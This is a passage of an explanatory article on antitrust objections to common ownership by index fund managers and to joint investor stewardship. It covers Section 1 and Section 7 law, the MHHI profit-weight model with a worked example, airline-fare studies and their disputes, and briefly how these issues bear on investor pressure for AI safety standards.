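# Antitrust objections to investors acting together, from common ownership and coal to AI safety standards

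## Why shared ownership and joint stewardship raise antitrust questions

Common ownership, which lawyers also call horizontal shareholding, means that the same investors hold shares in several competing companies. It is now the norm among large listed companies in the United States, mainly because three index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street (the Big Three), hold a stake in nearly all of them. Shares give investors votes and access to management. Stewardship covers what investors do with the shares they hold: voting, talking to management, filing proposals and joining initiatives with other investors.

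Antitrust law protects competition between companies, and for most of its history it seldom affected ordinary shareholders. Two objections have changed that. The structural objection is that rivals with the same owners have less reason to compete for customers, even if those owners never communicate. The conduct objection is that investors who press a whole industry in the same direction may be acting like a cartel. Thirteen states led by Texas have raised both objections in a federal suit that accuses the Big Three of holding down coal production.

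### Index funds and the Big Three

An index is a list of companies, usually weighted by market value. The best known is the S&P 500, which lists about 500 large American companies. An index fund buys shares in every company on the list in proportion to its weight, and changes its holdings only when the list or the weights change. An S&P 500 fund owns both Ford and General Motors, for example, without anyone at the fund deciding which is the better buy. Vanguard's S&P 500 fund had 503 holdings at the end of July 2026, with 7.55% of its money in the chip designer Nvidia. A saver who puts in $1,000 therefore buys about $75 of Nvidia, along with a small stake in every Nvidia competitor in the index.

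Vanguard opened the first index fund for ordinary savers in 1976. Passive funds still held only 0.44% of the US stock market in 1993, but by 2021 they held 16%, according to figures from Jiang and colleagues cited in *Enhanced indexation using both equity assets and index options* (2025). An index fund needs no stock pickers, and a fund of $500 billion costs only a little more to run than one of $5 billion, so the biggest managers can charge the lowest fees and draw in most of the new money. Bebchuk and Hirst found in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the Big Three had almost quadrupled their combined stake in S&P 500 companies over two decades, and expected them to keep growing.

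BlackRock managed $15.49 trillion at the end of September 2026, up from $13.46 trillion a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *BlackRock profit jumps as resilient markets lift fees* (2026). Vanguard reports managing $13.3 trillion at the end of July, and State Street's *2Q26 Earnings Fact Sheet* (2026) gives $6.3 trillion at the end of June. These totals include bonds and foreign assets, so they are a poor guide to who owns a given American company.

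The stake in each company is the better measure for that, and estimates differ. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* puts the three managers' combined holding at around 20% of the average S&P 500 company. A review on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Say on Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers* (2026), gives a lower figure of 15–16% of the index, but still ranks the three as the top shareholders in more than 75% of its companies. Their combined stake in a single company can exceed both estimates. At S&P Global, which produces the index, base.report lists Vanguard with 10.2% in late 2025, BlackRock with 8.5% and State Street with 4.7%.

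The pattern extends beyond the United States and beyond three firms. In *Corporate financialization in the age of asset managers*, Bua, Dosi and colleagues (2026) traced the holdings of 426 asset managers in listed companies worth at least $1 billion and found that the managers together held 40% of the equity. They also argue that this amounts to a new American financial imperialism, but one can use the 40% figure without accepting that thesis.

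### Who votes the shares

The money in a fund belongs to its investors, who receive the dividends and bear the losses. The manager votes the fund's shares and earns a small percentage of the assets as a fee. US rules require managers to vote in their clients' interest and funds to publish how they voted, but no rule requires managers to ask clients first. Vanguard is unusual because its funds own the company and the funds' investors own the funds, but Vanguard's staff still normally decide how to vote.

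Their share of the votes cast is also larger than their share of the stock, because many other shareholders don't vote. The Harvard forum's review cites a study in which about 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutions did not vote. If a quarter of a company's shares go unvoted, an investor voting a 20% stake casts about 27% of the votes.

All three managers have begun offering some of this power to fund investors. Under "voting choice" programmes, investors pick a voting policy from a short menu and the manager applies it to their portion of the shares. Vanguard's programme now covers 22 million investors and more than $3.6 trillion of assets. Few people take up the offer, so in practice the managers still hold the votes. Semafor reports that less than 1% of eligible investors did so in 2024 (82,000 of 10 million). *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) puts take-up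 in Vanguard's pilot at 2%.

In a more substantial, internal change, Vanguard divided the management of its US funds on January 12, 2026 between two subsidiaries with separate stewardship teams. Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* shows that one team would vote about 719 million of its roughly 845 million Amazon shares and the other about 127 million. Shareholder Forum (2025) describes similar splits at all three managers. Because two teams can disagree, it is harder to see the manager as a single decision-maker, although at Vanguard one parent still owns both advisers.

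### The tools of stewardship and the universal owner

Investors' most direct tool for influencing a company is the vote at its annual meeting. Shareholders elect directors, give an opinion on executive pay and vote on proposals from other shareholders, most of which are only advisory. A vote against a director is a stronger threat than a vote for an advisory proposal because the director could lose their seat. Between meetings, investors talk to management in private, which they call engagement, and executives listen partly because those investors can vote. An investor that wants more can file its own proposal. An index fund can hardly sell its shares, since it must hold whatever the index holds.

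Joint initiatives are at the far end of the scale. Investors sign a common statement of aims, divide the target companies among themselves and speak to each company with the backing of the whole group. Climate Action 100+ (CA100+) organises this kind of engagement with large greenhouse gas emitters. In the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM), the managers themselves pledge to align their portfolios with net-zero emissions. Both initiatives are central to the coal suit.

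The Big Three are cautious stewards, judging by their votes. Vanguard backed 8.6% of dissident candidates for board seats at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US index, while State Street backed 11% and BlackRock 14%, according to data from the research firm Diligent reported in Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three*. Average shareholder support for environmental and social proposals fell from 18.8% in the 2023 voting year to 11.6% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). Morningstar, a research firm, compared the ten largest US managers with the next forty, found that the ten side with management far more often, and called this "the opposite of coordinated activity". That fairly describes the fifty as a group, but it doesn't settle whether the ten coordinate with one another, and voting records cannot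 show what managers say in private meetings.

An investor with shares in 500 companies may still care how any one of them behaves. The usual explanation is that it is a universal owner, an investor so diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Suppose a manager's funds hold 8% of every listed company. One company saves $100 million by skipping a safety measure, and the resulting accident costs other listed companies $300 million. If the company escapes paying for the damage, investors who own only its shares come out ahead, but the manager's clients gain $8 million on that company and lose $24 million on the rest. They would have been better off with the safety measure, and the manager has votes it can use to insist on one. Climate stewardship rests on the same reasoning, since a company's emissions do damage across the portfolio.

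The same arithmetic worries antitrust lawyers. Suppose the company cuts its prices instead, earns an extra $100 million and takes $300 million of profit away from its rivals. The clients again lose $16 million, but this time because of competition. Bua and colleagues conclude more generally that universal owners care more about the joint profits of a portfolio than about the profits of any one firm. Their data show who owns what, but not how managers use their influence.

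There is also good reason to doubt that a manager would work hard for either result. At a fee of 0.05% a year, sparing clients a loss of $16 million brings the manager about $8,000 a year in extra fees. Rival funds that track the same index get the same benefit and pay nothing towards it, so each manager would rather leave stewardship to the others. A joint initiative gets round this by sharing the cost and combining the votes, but it also creates an agreement, which receives the closest scrutiny under antitrust law.

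### What Section 1 and Section 7 forbid

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements in restraint of trade. Almost every business contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court has long read the law to cover only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must prove that separate parties agreed and that what they agreed on unreasonably restrained competition. An investor who acts alone therefore cannot violate Section 1, whatever the effect on the market. The government can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and private victims can sue for three times their losses.

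Courts judge reasonableness in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they automatically condemn certain types of agreement, chiefly those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. The plaintiff need not show that prices rose, and the defendants may not argue that the price was fair or the purpose good. Under the rule of reason, the court looks at the agreement's actual effects. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in a defined market, such as higher prices, lower output or worse quality. The defendants may answer that the agreement helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

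If all the bakers in a town agree on a minimum price for bread, for example, the per se rule applies, and proving the agreement nearly decides the case. If they agree on a common label for allergens, a court would examine how the label affects the market, including whether it helps customers compare loaves or whether the large bakers designed it to shut out a small one. The choice of rule often settles the outcome because proving market effects is expensive and uncertain.

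Section 7 of the Clayton Act, from 1914, forbids anyone to acquire all or any part of a company's stock where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It is usually used against mergers, and the word "may" lets the government stop one before any harm occurs. It does not require an agreement between investors, so a single manager could in principle break it alone. But it exempts people who buy shares "solely for investment" and neither use them nor try to use them to substantially lessen competition. Index fund managers routinely rely on this exemption, as Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) point out in *Guilt by (Climate) Association*, an article critical of the coal suit.

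### The structural objection and the conduct objection

The structural objection is that shared ownership may itself weaken competition, even if nobody coordinates. If the executives of two airlines know that the same funds are the largest shareholders of both, and that those funds gain nothing when one airline takes profit from the other, they may compete a little less hard. Evidence of this effect has to come from statistical analysis of prices, output and ownership across many markets. Section 1 does not apply, because nobody has agreed to anything. Section 7 might, but a manager that has only bought and held shares can claim the investment exemption. The natural remedy would be a limit on holdings, which would greatly affect how ordinary people save. Partly for that reason, the academic critics of common ownership, Hanawalt and Fitch note, have aimed their proposals at concentrated markets,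 where a few sellers dominate.

The conduct objection is about what investors did, and it requires either an agreement, which brings in Section 1, or an active use of shares to weaken competition, which can lose an investor the exemption in Section 7. The evidence is the same kind as in any conspiracy case, such as emails, minutes, public pledges and votes, and the remedy can be as narrow as an order to stop. The objection can apply even to investors with small stakes. Twenty pension funds with half a percent each could face a Section 1 claim if they agreed to make an industry cut its output. A manager that held 10% of every company in the industry but never voted or spoke to anyone would face only the structural objection.

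In practice, plaintiffs combine shared ownership and joint stewardship in one argument. They cite investors' large holdings as the motive and means, and their joint initiatives as the agreement. This is awkward for investors, because universal owners usually justify stewardship by saying that they look after the whole portfolio rather than a single company, and that is also the motive a plaintiff needs to establish.

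People who want AI companies to be more careful run into both objections. Several of those companies are publicly listed and have the same owners. At the end of 2025, Vanguard's funds held about 950 million shares of Alphabet, Google's parent, and 845 million of Amazon. Both companies train their own AI models. If shared owners do soften competition, they might also slow the race to release more powerful systems. Some people who worry about AI safety would welcome that, but an antitrust court would see products that arrive later or in smaller numbers as a typical form of harm.

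The conduct objection bears on what those people might ask investors to do. Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report* lists several AI-related proposals among that year's social shareholder proposals, and an investor who votes for one on its own judgement has made no agreement with anyone. But if a group of investors decide together that every frontier developer, meaning every company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, must pass the same safety tests before a release, that is an agreement. Whether a court saw it as closer to the bakers' allergen label or to their minimum price would depend on its terms.

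## How shared owners could soften competition

The structural objection rests on a model of how a company behaves when its shareholders also own its rival. Economists developed this model long before index funds were large. Rotemberg (1984), in *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance*, reasoned that cheaper trading lets investors spread their money over more companies, and that companies serving such investors have less reason to compete. Bresnahan and Salop (1986), in *Quantifying the competitive effects of production joint ventures*, devised a concentration index for cases where competitors own a business together. Gordon (1990), in *Do Publicly Traded Corporations Act in the Public Interest?*, argued more generally that shareholders should care how a manager's decisions affect more than their shares in that one company. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects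 of Partial Ownership*, provided a general framework for partial stakes, and most later work on common ownership builds on it.

### From shareholdings to a profit weight

Salop and O'Brien distinguish an investor's cash-flow share from its control share, though owning stock usually brings both. The cash-flow share is the fraction of the company's profit the investor receives. The control share is the weight the company's managers give to the investor's interests when they make decisions. A founder whose special shares carry ten votes each can have most of the control while receiving little of the profit. An investor with only non-voting shares has a cash-flow share but no control.

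Take two competitors, A and B. An investor's income from the industry is its cash-flow share in A times A's profit, plus its cash-flow share in B times B's profit. The model assumes that A's managers add up these incomes across all of A's shareholders, counting each one in proportion to its control share, and then do whatever makes the total largest. Dividing the total by the number that multiplies A's own profit leaves a simpler goal:

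A's profit + w × B's profit

w = Σ (control share in A × cash-flow share in B) ÷ Σ (control share in A × cash-flow share in A)

Σ means the sum over all of A's shareholders, and w is the profit weight. If w is 0, A's managers ignore B. If it is 1, they value a dollar of B's profit as much as a dollar of their own, as if the two firms had merged. The weight can exceed 1 if the investors who control A own more of B than of A.

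How the weight affects prices depends on how firms compete. The usual assumption is that each firm chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. If A sells one more unit, it earns the price minus the cost of making that unit, but the price falls slightly on every unit that A and B already sell. A's managers count all of the loss on A's units and a fraction w of the loss on B's. They stop expanding when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, so a higher weight w makes them stop sooner and leads to a higher price.

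Rearranged, the same condition gives each firm's margin, which is the part of the price above cost, divided by the price:

A's margin = (A's market share + w × B's market share) ÷ elasticity of demand

The elasticity is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The industry's average margin, weighted by market share, equals the Modified Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (MHHI) divided by the elasticity. The MHHI is the sum of two parts. The first is the ordinary index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly when shares are in percent. The second, called the MHHI delta, accounts for shared owners. To calculate it, researchers multiply each firm's weight on each rival by the two firms' market shares, then add up the results.

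### A worked example

Suppose two equal firms sell the same product, which costs $10 a unit to make, and the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit they produce between them. If they have no owners in common, each produces 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900.

Now suppose three index funds each own 7% of both firms. Each firm also has its own founder, who holds 20% of it and none of the other, and thousands of small investors hold the remaining 59%. Assume for now that each holder's control share equals their cash-flow share, which economists call proportional control. The formula multiplies these two shares for each holder, so the small investors' tiny holdings add almost nothing. The top of the fraction is 3 × 0.07², or 0.0147. The bottom adds the founder's 0.20², for a total of 0.0547. The profit weight is therefore about 0.27.

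With these costs and this demand, each firm's output is 90 ÷ (3 + w), or 27.5 units, and the price rises to about $45. The MHHI exceeds the ordinary index by 2 × 0.27 × 50 × 50, or about 1,340 points. For comparison, the 2023 US merger guidelines presume harm when a merger adds more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market.

| Owners | Profit weight | Price | Total output | Profit per firm | MHHI |
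|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared owners | 0 | $40 | 60 | $900 | 5,000 |
| Three funds and a founder at each firm | 0.27 | $45 | 55 | $962 | 6,340 |
| Three funds and no founders | 1 | $55 | 45 | $1,013 | 10,000 |

Both firms earn more once the funds invest, so the founders also gain. Yet each founder would still like their own firm to produce more. If B keeps producing 27.5 units, A could earn about $976 by producing 31.2, but B would earn less. The profit weight measures how much the funds' interests keep A from doing this.

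In the model, firms choose quantities, but the weakening of competition does not depend entirely on that assumption. *PCO and innovation*, a paper on companies that hold stakes in their rivals, cites models in which such stakes also weaken competition when firms set prices. The size of the effect depends on the form of competition, so the $45 is an illustration, not a forecast for any real market.

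### What the model assumes about control

If the founders now sell all their shares to small investors, the funds still own 7% each but become the only large holders. The profit weight rises to almost exactly 1 and the price to $55, the monopoly level. The funds together own just 21% of each firm. The other 79% may belong to people who own only one of the two firms and would gain if it competed harder, but each of them holds too few shares to affect the profit weight.

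Smaller stakes would hardly change this. If each fund owned 1%, and every other holder owned 0.01% of a single firm, the weight would still be about 0.76, although the funds would own only 3% between them. Under proportional control, an investor's influence depends on its size relative to the other holders, so even a modest stake carries a lot of influence when all the others are much smaller.

That makes some sense, since small shareholders often don't vote. But 21% is well short of a majority, and most of a company's owners would be pleased if its managers raised profits by taking business from a rival. Managers without a dominant shareholder may also pursue their own interests.

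The same shareholdings can produce any price from $40 to $55, depending on what is assumed about control. In the case with founders, if each founder runs their firm without regard to anyone else, the weight is 0 and the price is $40. If the three funds always vote together and the small investors never vote, the funds win every ballot by 21 to 20. Treating that as full control gives a weight of 1 and a price of $55. If the funds merged into a single fund with 21% and control stayed proportional, the weight would rise from 0.27 to 0.52 and the price to about $49, even though no saver would own anything new. O'Brien, who helped to create the model, later wrote in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that how ownership becomes control was still unsettled, and complained that the empirical work behind the policy debate was poorly connected to the theory.

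Data on shareholdings often come from Form 13F, a quarterly report that large institutional investors file with the US securities regulator. It leaves out founders and other individuals. *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership* (Hemphill and Kahan, 2020) cites a survey of 375 listed companies, based on 1995 data, in which an individual was the largest owner at 52% of them and held 32% on average. A researcher who used only Form 13F data for the two firms above would miss the founders and calculate a weight of 1 instead of 0.27.

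### Voting and private meetings

A profit weight summarises the influence of shared owners but doesn't show how they exert it. Hemphill and Kahan, two law professors at New York University, examined each channel that other scholars had proposed, asking whether investors could use it, whether it would raise the value of their holdings, and whether fund managers would have any interest in trying.

They first distinguish cartels from the situation the profit weight describes. When an investor persuades both firms to cut output together, every shareholder gets richer, including the founders, so nobody at either firm has a reason to object. The profit weight applies when shared owners want a company to give up some of its own profit to benefit a rival, while the founder wants the company to keep it. Because a founder with a large stake lowers the MHHI, a study that links the MHHI to higher prices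 cannot be evidence that investors organised a cartel. Plaintiffs usually separate these two antitrust objections less sharply.

Voting is the most visible channel, but shareholders don't vote on prices. Director elections usually have one candidate per seat, and Hemphill and Kahan know of no evidence that candidates in uncontested elections stand for a particular competitive strategy. Merger votes show that funds can take their other holdings into account. Matvos and Ostrovsky found that funds with shares in the target were more likely to back deals that lost money for the buyer's shareholders, but Harford, Jenter and Li concluded that such overlaps were too small to matter in most acquisitions. Shareholders also vote on a merger as a single, well-publicised question, and they have no similar vote on everyday pricing.

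Private meetings would give investors more scope to influence how companies compete. A fund manager that owned 10% of American Airlines and 10% of Delta but none of United would want American to compete less on the routes it shares with Delta and harder on those it shares with United. The fund manager's staff would have to identify those routes, explain the plan to American's executives, give them a reason to accept a lower profit, and check that they had complied.

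Hemphill and Kahan doubt that a large fund manager could do all this. Its industry analysts know the most about airlines but don't control its votes. The staff who do control them normally discuss executive pay, succession and risk controls, and lack the knowledge to discuss fares. A hypothetical stewardship team of 50 people covering 5,000 companies would have about two working days a year for each company.

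The portfolio managers who choose stocks for particular funds may also have conflicting interests. At the end of 2016, Fidelity as a whole held 5.5% of Southwest, 7.6% of JetBlue and 10.7% of Spirit. But Fidelity's Contrafund held 2.0% of Southwest and no other airline, so its manager would have lost money if Southwest had competed less to help the others. Index funds have less of this problem because each one usually holds the whole industry. They also have less need for analysts who know the industry well.

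A plan involving so many people should leave evidence, particularly when some of them stand to lose by it, so Hemphill and Kahan count the absence of direct evidence against this channel. They also cite a sample of 57,584 calls in which companies discussed their results with investors and analysts. BlackRock's analysts took part in 173 of the calls, Fidelity's in 74, and State Street's and Vanguard's in fewer than 71 each. Those numbers prove little, since nobody would use a recorded public call to ask a company to stop competing, and the organisational problems are a better argument against the channel.

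### Pay and passivity

Executive pay looks more promising as a channel because fund managers vote on it regularly and raise it in meetings. Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz propose that common owners leave executives with weaker incentives. An executive whose pay depends little on performance will work less hard to cut costs. Higher costs lead to higher prices, and rivals with the same owners benefit. This can happen without anyone mentioning competition, as long as the owners don't demand the steep bonuses that a founder would want. The four economists found that pay was less sensitive to performance where common ownership was higher.

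Other researchers have reached different results. According to Hemphill and Kahan's survey, DeSimone found mostly no significant relationship, while Kwon found that common ownership was associated with more pay for outperforming rivals, the opposite of what the theory predicts. All these studies relied on Form 13F data, which leaves out many founders.

The theory also has a difficulty in that weak incentives discourage every kind of effort, including effort that benefits the shared owners. An airline executive with a flat salary may not bother to undercut Delta, but may not bother to find a cheaper headquarters either, and the waste costs the shared owners money. Hemphill and Kahan conclude that weak incentives would benefit these owners only where most of an executive's effort would otherwise go into taking profit from companies that the same investors own.

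They make an exception for relative pay, which rewards executives for doing better than their competitors. A price war that costs a company $10 million and its rival $30 million would raise the bonus of an executive whose pay depends on the gap between them. Shared owners lose money on both companies, so they have good reason to prefer a bonus that depends on the company's own profit. They can choose that bonus without giving up incentives altogether, which makes this version of the pay argument much easier to believe.

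The theory that requires the fewest assumptions is that shared owners simply don't push companies to compete. A founder with 20% of one airline would press it to win passengers from its competitors, but an index fund that owns shares in all of them would not. Without that pressure, executives may compete less hard. Elhauge (2019), in *The Causal Mechanisms of Horizontal Shareholding*, objects to critics who want definitive proof of the mechanism before anyone acts on the statistical findings. In earlier work he argued that no communication is necessary, because managers know who their main shareholders are and that those shareholders gain when competition weakens.

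Passivity cannot explain every pattern the theory is supposed to explain, because it predicts softer competition only when an index fund replaces an active owner such as a founder. If the fund buys its stake from thousands of small investors, the MHHI rises, but one set of passive owners has replaced another and the company's executives are under no less pressure than before. A proper test would therefore look at whether founders and similar owners are present, which the MHHI does not separate from the size of the funds. Hemphill and Kahan also question whether executives think it is their job to look after their shareholders' other investments.

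They propose a mechanism of their own, selective omission, in which an investor advises a company but leaves out some advice. For example, an analyst at a fund manager urges American to save on overheads and to raise fares where they are too low, but doesn't mention routes where a fare cut would help American and hurt Delta. All the advice the analyst gives is good for American, so there is nothing incriminating to find. The effect on fares could still be small, depending on how often the analyst would otherwise have recommended a fare cut and whether American would have listened.

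### Who gains from softer competition

All these channels assume that a fund manager wants to raise the combined value of its holdings. But the manager's fees give it only a small share of any gain. Hemphill and Kahan use figures showing that in 2016 equity index funds charged an average of 0.09% a year and actively managed ones 0.82%. According to The Sling, Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst argued that big index funds would earn no meaningful revenue by pressing companies to compete less.

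The profit weight can be much smaller if it counts what the fund manager earns instead of what its clients earn. If fees over ten years come to 0.9% of any gain, the weight in the example with founders falls from 0.27 to about 0.003, and the price returns to roughly $40. The fall is so large because the founders keep all of their own gains. Even a fund manager's small incentives could still matter if there were no founders or other large holders to outweigh them.

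Low fees and the temptation to leave the work to rival funds are strong objections to any channel that takes effort or carries legal risk, but much weaker objections to passivity, which takes no effort. Slow channels such as pay also require investors to hold their shares for a long time. Active US equity funds replaced about 51% of their holdings in 2011, while index mutual funds replaced 9%. Index funds thus hold shares long enough for the theory to work but have the weakest incentives and the fewest analysts, while active managers have better incentives but often sell before a change in pay could affect prices.

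A universal owner may not want higher prices. In the worked example with founders, the two firms together gain about $124 when the price rises from $40 to $45, and their buyers lose about $284. Suppose the buyers are listed companies that bear the whole loss, and each fund also owns 7% of them. Each fund then gains about $9 through the sellers and loses about $20 through the buyers. O'Brien treats owners who span many industries as a separate issue for the theory. The argument that shared owners soften competition is strongest where the buyers are households or companies in which the funds hold no shares.

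### When shared owners help

The same weight on a rival's profit can also lead a company to do something useful. Research is the main example, because competitors often learn from it without paying. Suppose a project costs $100 million and, before that cost, raises the company's profit by $90 million. Once the rival has copied the results, its profit rises by $50 million. Managers who count only their own company's profit will turn the project down. Managers who give the rival's profit a weight of 0.27 will count a benefit of $103.5 million and go ahead.

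Research can also take customers away from a rival. If the project instead brought the company $110 million and cost the rival $50 million, a company without shared owners would go ahead. Managers who give the rival's loss a weight of 0.27 would count the benefit as $96.5 million and drop the project. Whether common ownership leads to more research therefore depends on which effect is larger.

López and Vives (2019) worked this out for an industry in which companies invest in cutting their costs and part of each saving spreads to competitors. When little spreads, common ownership reduces both research and output. At intermediate levels, companies do more research but still produce less, so buyers pay more despite the lower costs. Costs can fall far enough for output to rise, which benefits buyers, only when a large part of the savings spreads. This argument for common ownership is therefore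 weak for products that rivals cannot easily imitate. It might apply better to methods for testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, since a competing developer can reuse a published test at little cost.

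## What studies of airlines, banks, cereal and other industries found

The profit weight describes what shared owners might want from a company, but we need data to learn whether companies act on it. Almost all the work on this question was theoretical until three economists studied American airlines in the mid-2010s. Their result caught the attention of regulators and law professors, and much of the research since has tried to confirm it, overturn it or repeat it in another industry.

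### Airline fares

Airlines suit this kind of research because economists can treat each route as a separate market. The same carriers meet in different combinations on thousands of routes, and the US Department of Transportation publishes a 10% sample of tickets every quarter. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, used the tickets from 2001 to 2014 to calculate each carrier's average fare on each route in each quarter, which gave them over a million observations. They took ownership data from Form 13F filings and added other holders of 5% or more from the airlines' own filings, so the data include large individual owners, such as a man who held 20.3% of Allegiant Air.

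The MHHI delta is the part of the concentration index that comes from shared owners. Its average across the airline routes studied rose from about 1,400 points in 2001 to about 2,500 in 2014. Under the merger guidelines of the time, a merger was presumed harmful if it added more than 200 points in a highly concentrated market.

They then tested whether a carrier's fare on a route rose when the delta on that route rose. They compared each route with itself over time, to remove the influence of permanent features such as its length, and with other routes in the same quarter, to remove the influence of anything that affected all airlines at once. They also adjusted for the ordinary HHI, local incomes and competition from low-cost carriers. Fares on the average route were an estimated 3–7% higher than they would be if the airlines had separate owners, a large effect for an industry whose average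 net profit margin was 4% in 2015.

Passenger numbers fell on routes where the delta rose, and the estimate with the most controls implies about 4% fewer passengers on the average route. This is evidence against the possibility that growing demand raised fares and that investors bought shares in several airlines because they expected that growth, since growing demand would also have raised passenger numbers. The timing also fits an effect of ownership on fares, because fares changed after ownership did, not before.

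### BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors

Ownership may still change for reasons related to fares, so Azar and colleagues looked for a natural experiment, in this case a change in ownership that had nothing to do with airlines. They used BlackRock's $13.5 billion bid in June 2009 for Barclays Global Investors, the asset management arm of the British bank Barclays. Barclays wanted to strengthen its balance sheet after the financial crisis, and airline shares made up only a small part of the two asset managers' portfolios.

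The deal affected some routes much more than others. Barclays was the fifth-largest shareholder of AirTran and BlackRock the seventeenth, and together they would have been the second-largest. At American, Barclays had a large stake but BlackRock had none, so combining the portfolios made no difference. Azar and colleagues calculated how much the delta on each route would have risen in early 2009 if one owner had already held both portfolios. The average increase was 91 points. They compared fares on the third of routes where the predicted rise was largest and the third where it was smallest. The gap in fares showed no trend before the announcement, but after the deal closed, fares rose more on the routes it affected most.

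They estimated from this that the deal itself raised average fares by about 0.5%, and that common ownership as a whole raised them by 10–12%. The second figure is much less secure, because it extrapolates from the response to an average change of 91 points to a level of about 2,000. Of five comparisons between early 2009 and later years, only those for 2012 and 2014 were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The average over all five was also significant.

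In the years after 2009, the economy was recovering from a recession, United merged with Continental, Southwest bought AirTran, and American went bankrupt and then merged with US Airways. The study adjusts for all of these events, but such adjustments are seldom complete. Lewellen and Lowry (2021) criticised studies that use mergers between fund managers to measure ownership effects. They found that the companies affected by these mergers had also reacted differently to the financial crisis, and that little robust evidence of an ownership effect remained once they allowed for this. They studied many industries together, so their work does not refute the airline result, but their criticism applies especially to a study based on a 2009 deal.

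### Market shares and the dispute over placebos

The larger dispute is about the MHHI delta, which depends on market shares as well as ownership. Suppose airlines A, B and C carry 50%, 30% and 20% of the passengers on a route. A and B each give the other's profits a weight of 0.5, and C shares no owners with either. The delta is 1,500. If C then cuts its fares, and B's share falls to 20% while C's rises to 30%, the delta falls to 1,000 even though ownership has not changed.

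Average fares have fallen too, because of C's cut. A researcher who saw fares and measured common ownership fall together might conclude that one caused the other. Adjusting for the ordinary HHI does not help, since it is 3,800 both before and after. Economists call this problem endogeneity, because the supposed cause depends partly on the outcome. O'Brien and Waehrer raised it in 2017, and Azar and colleagues acknowledged it in their paper, though they expected it to make their estimates too low.

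Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, argued that market shares explained the whole result. They tested market shares and ownership separately by replacing each in turn with placebos, which are deliberately false data, as they explain in a summary of the paper, *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022). With true market shares and false ownership, the delta still had a large, significant correlation with fares. The correlation disappeared when they used true ownership and false market shares.

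Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry"*, found a flaw in the second test. Dennis and colleagues had frozen each airline's market share at its level in a chosen quarter, but set it to zero whenever the airline was absent from the route. If two airlines each have half the passengers and one leaves, the "fixed" shares add up to only 50%, and the placebo delta drops to zero even though ownership has not changed. So the measure still changed with the number of airlines on a route, which also affects fares.

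Their replacement uses only the airlines present in two consecutive quarters. It averages the changes in the profit weights between those airlines and adds up the averages over time. This measure has almost no correlation with market shares, but it is still positively related to fares. When they used it to isolate the part of the MHHI delta that comes from ownership, the estimates implied that a delta of 2,000 points is associated with fares about 5–7% higher.

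The reply addresses the second test but not the first. If false ownership data also predict fares, the original regression is not evidence on its own. The rebuilt measure is better evidence because it depends much less on market shares. The reply makes no causal claim, and the new measure does not show what caused the higher fares, because investors choose which airlines to own.

A smaller disagreement is over who controls an airline during bankruptcy. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and the original study assumed that its shareholders kept control. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they assumed that shareholders lost their control or their claim on profits. Azar and colleagues accept that finding but object that the alternative assumption leaves nobody holding those rights, when in practice creditors would. Bankruptcy probably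 does not explain the original result, because the original study found similar estimates after leaving out the quarters with a bankruptcy.

How to measure control outside bankruptcy is harder to settle. The original study relied on the voting rights that investors report to the securities regulator. The correlation was no longer statistically significant when Dennis and colleagues assumed that investors could also influence companies by threatening to sell, or through meetings open to any shareholder. They also found that investors reported their voting rights inconsistently. The reply argues that the official data are probably more accurate than the alternative.

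### Airline owners with stakes in other industries

Both sides of that dispute left out the largest airline shareholders' stakes in other industries. Those stakes give a universal owner some reason to want lower fares, because travellers who pay less for tickets have more to spend on other companies' products.

Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, measured both motives with ticket data extended to 2019. They dropped the MHHI and used profit weights directly. For each airline, they calculated the average weight on other airlines and the average weight on S&P 500 companies outside the industry. At the end of 2014, both averages were 0.31 for United.

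At the average weights in the data, shared ownership within the industry raises fares by an estimated 6% to 7%, and shared ownership with other industries lowers them by about 5%. The net effect is an increase of less than 2%, well below the original estimates, though it was larger on some routes and negative on others.

The paper estimates that, at the average weights, the Big Three's stakes in rival airlines raise fares by about 10% and their stakes elsewhere lower them by about 9%. An average effect close to zero is a fairer summary than the abstract's, which links Big Three ownership to lower fares. The estimates support that link only for some routes. The two weights also tend to rise and fall together, because a fund that grows buys more of everything, so a modest error in either estimate could reverse the sign of the total.

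Azar and Vives also found that fares responded about twice as strongly to an airline's overall weight on its competitors as to its weight on its competitors on a given route. This counts against the idea that investors tell executives where to raise fares. It fits better with something that affects the whole company, such as weak pressure from passive owners or how its executives are paid.

### Bank fees and deposit rates

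Banking is a second test case, because people mostly choose among local branches and each county can serve as a market. Azar, Raina and Schmalz, in *Ultimate ownership and bank competition* (2021), collected the fees and interest rates of bank branches across the United States from 2003 to 2013. Because many banks have fund management arms that own shares in other banks, the researchers extended the MHHI to include these stakes. In 2013 the extended index was more than 2,500 points above the ordinary HHI.

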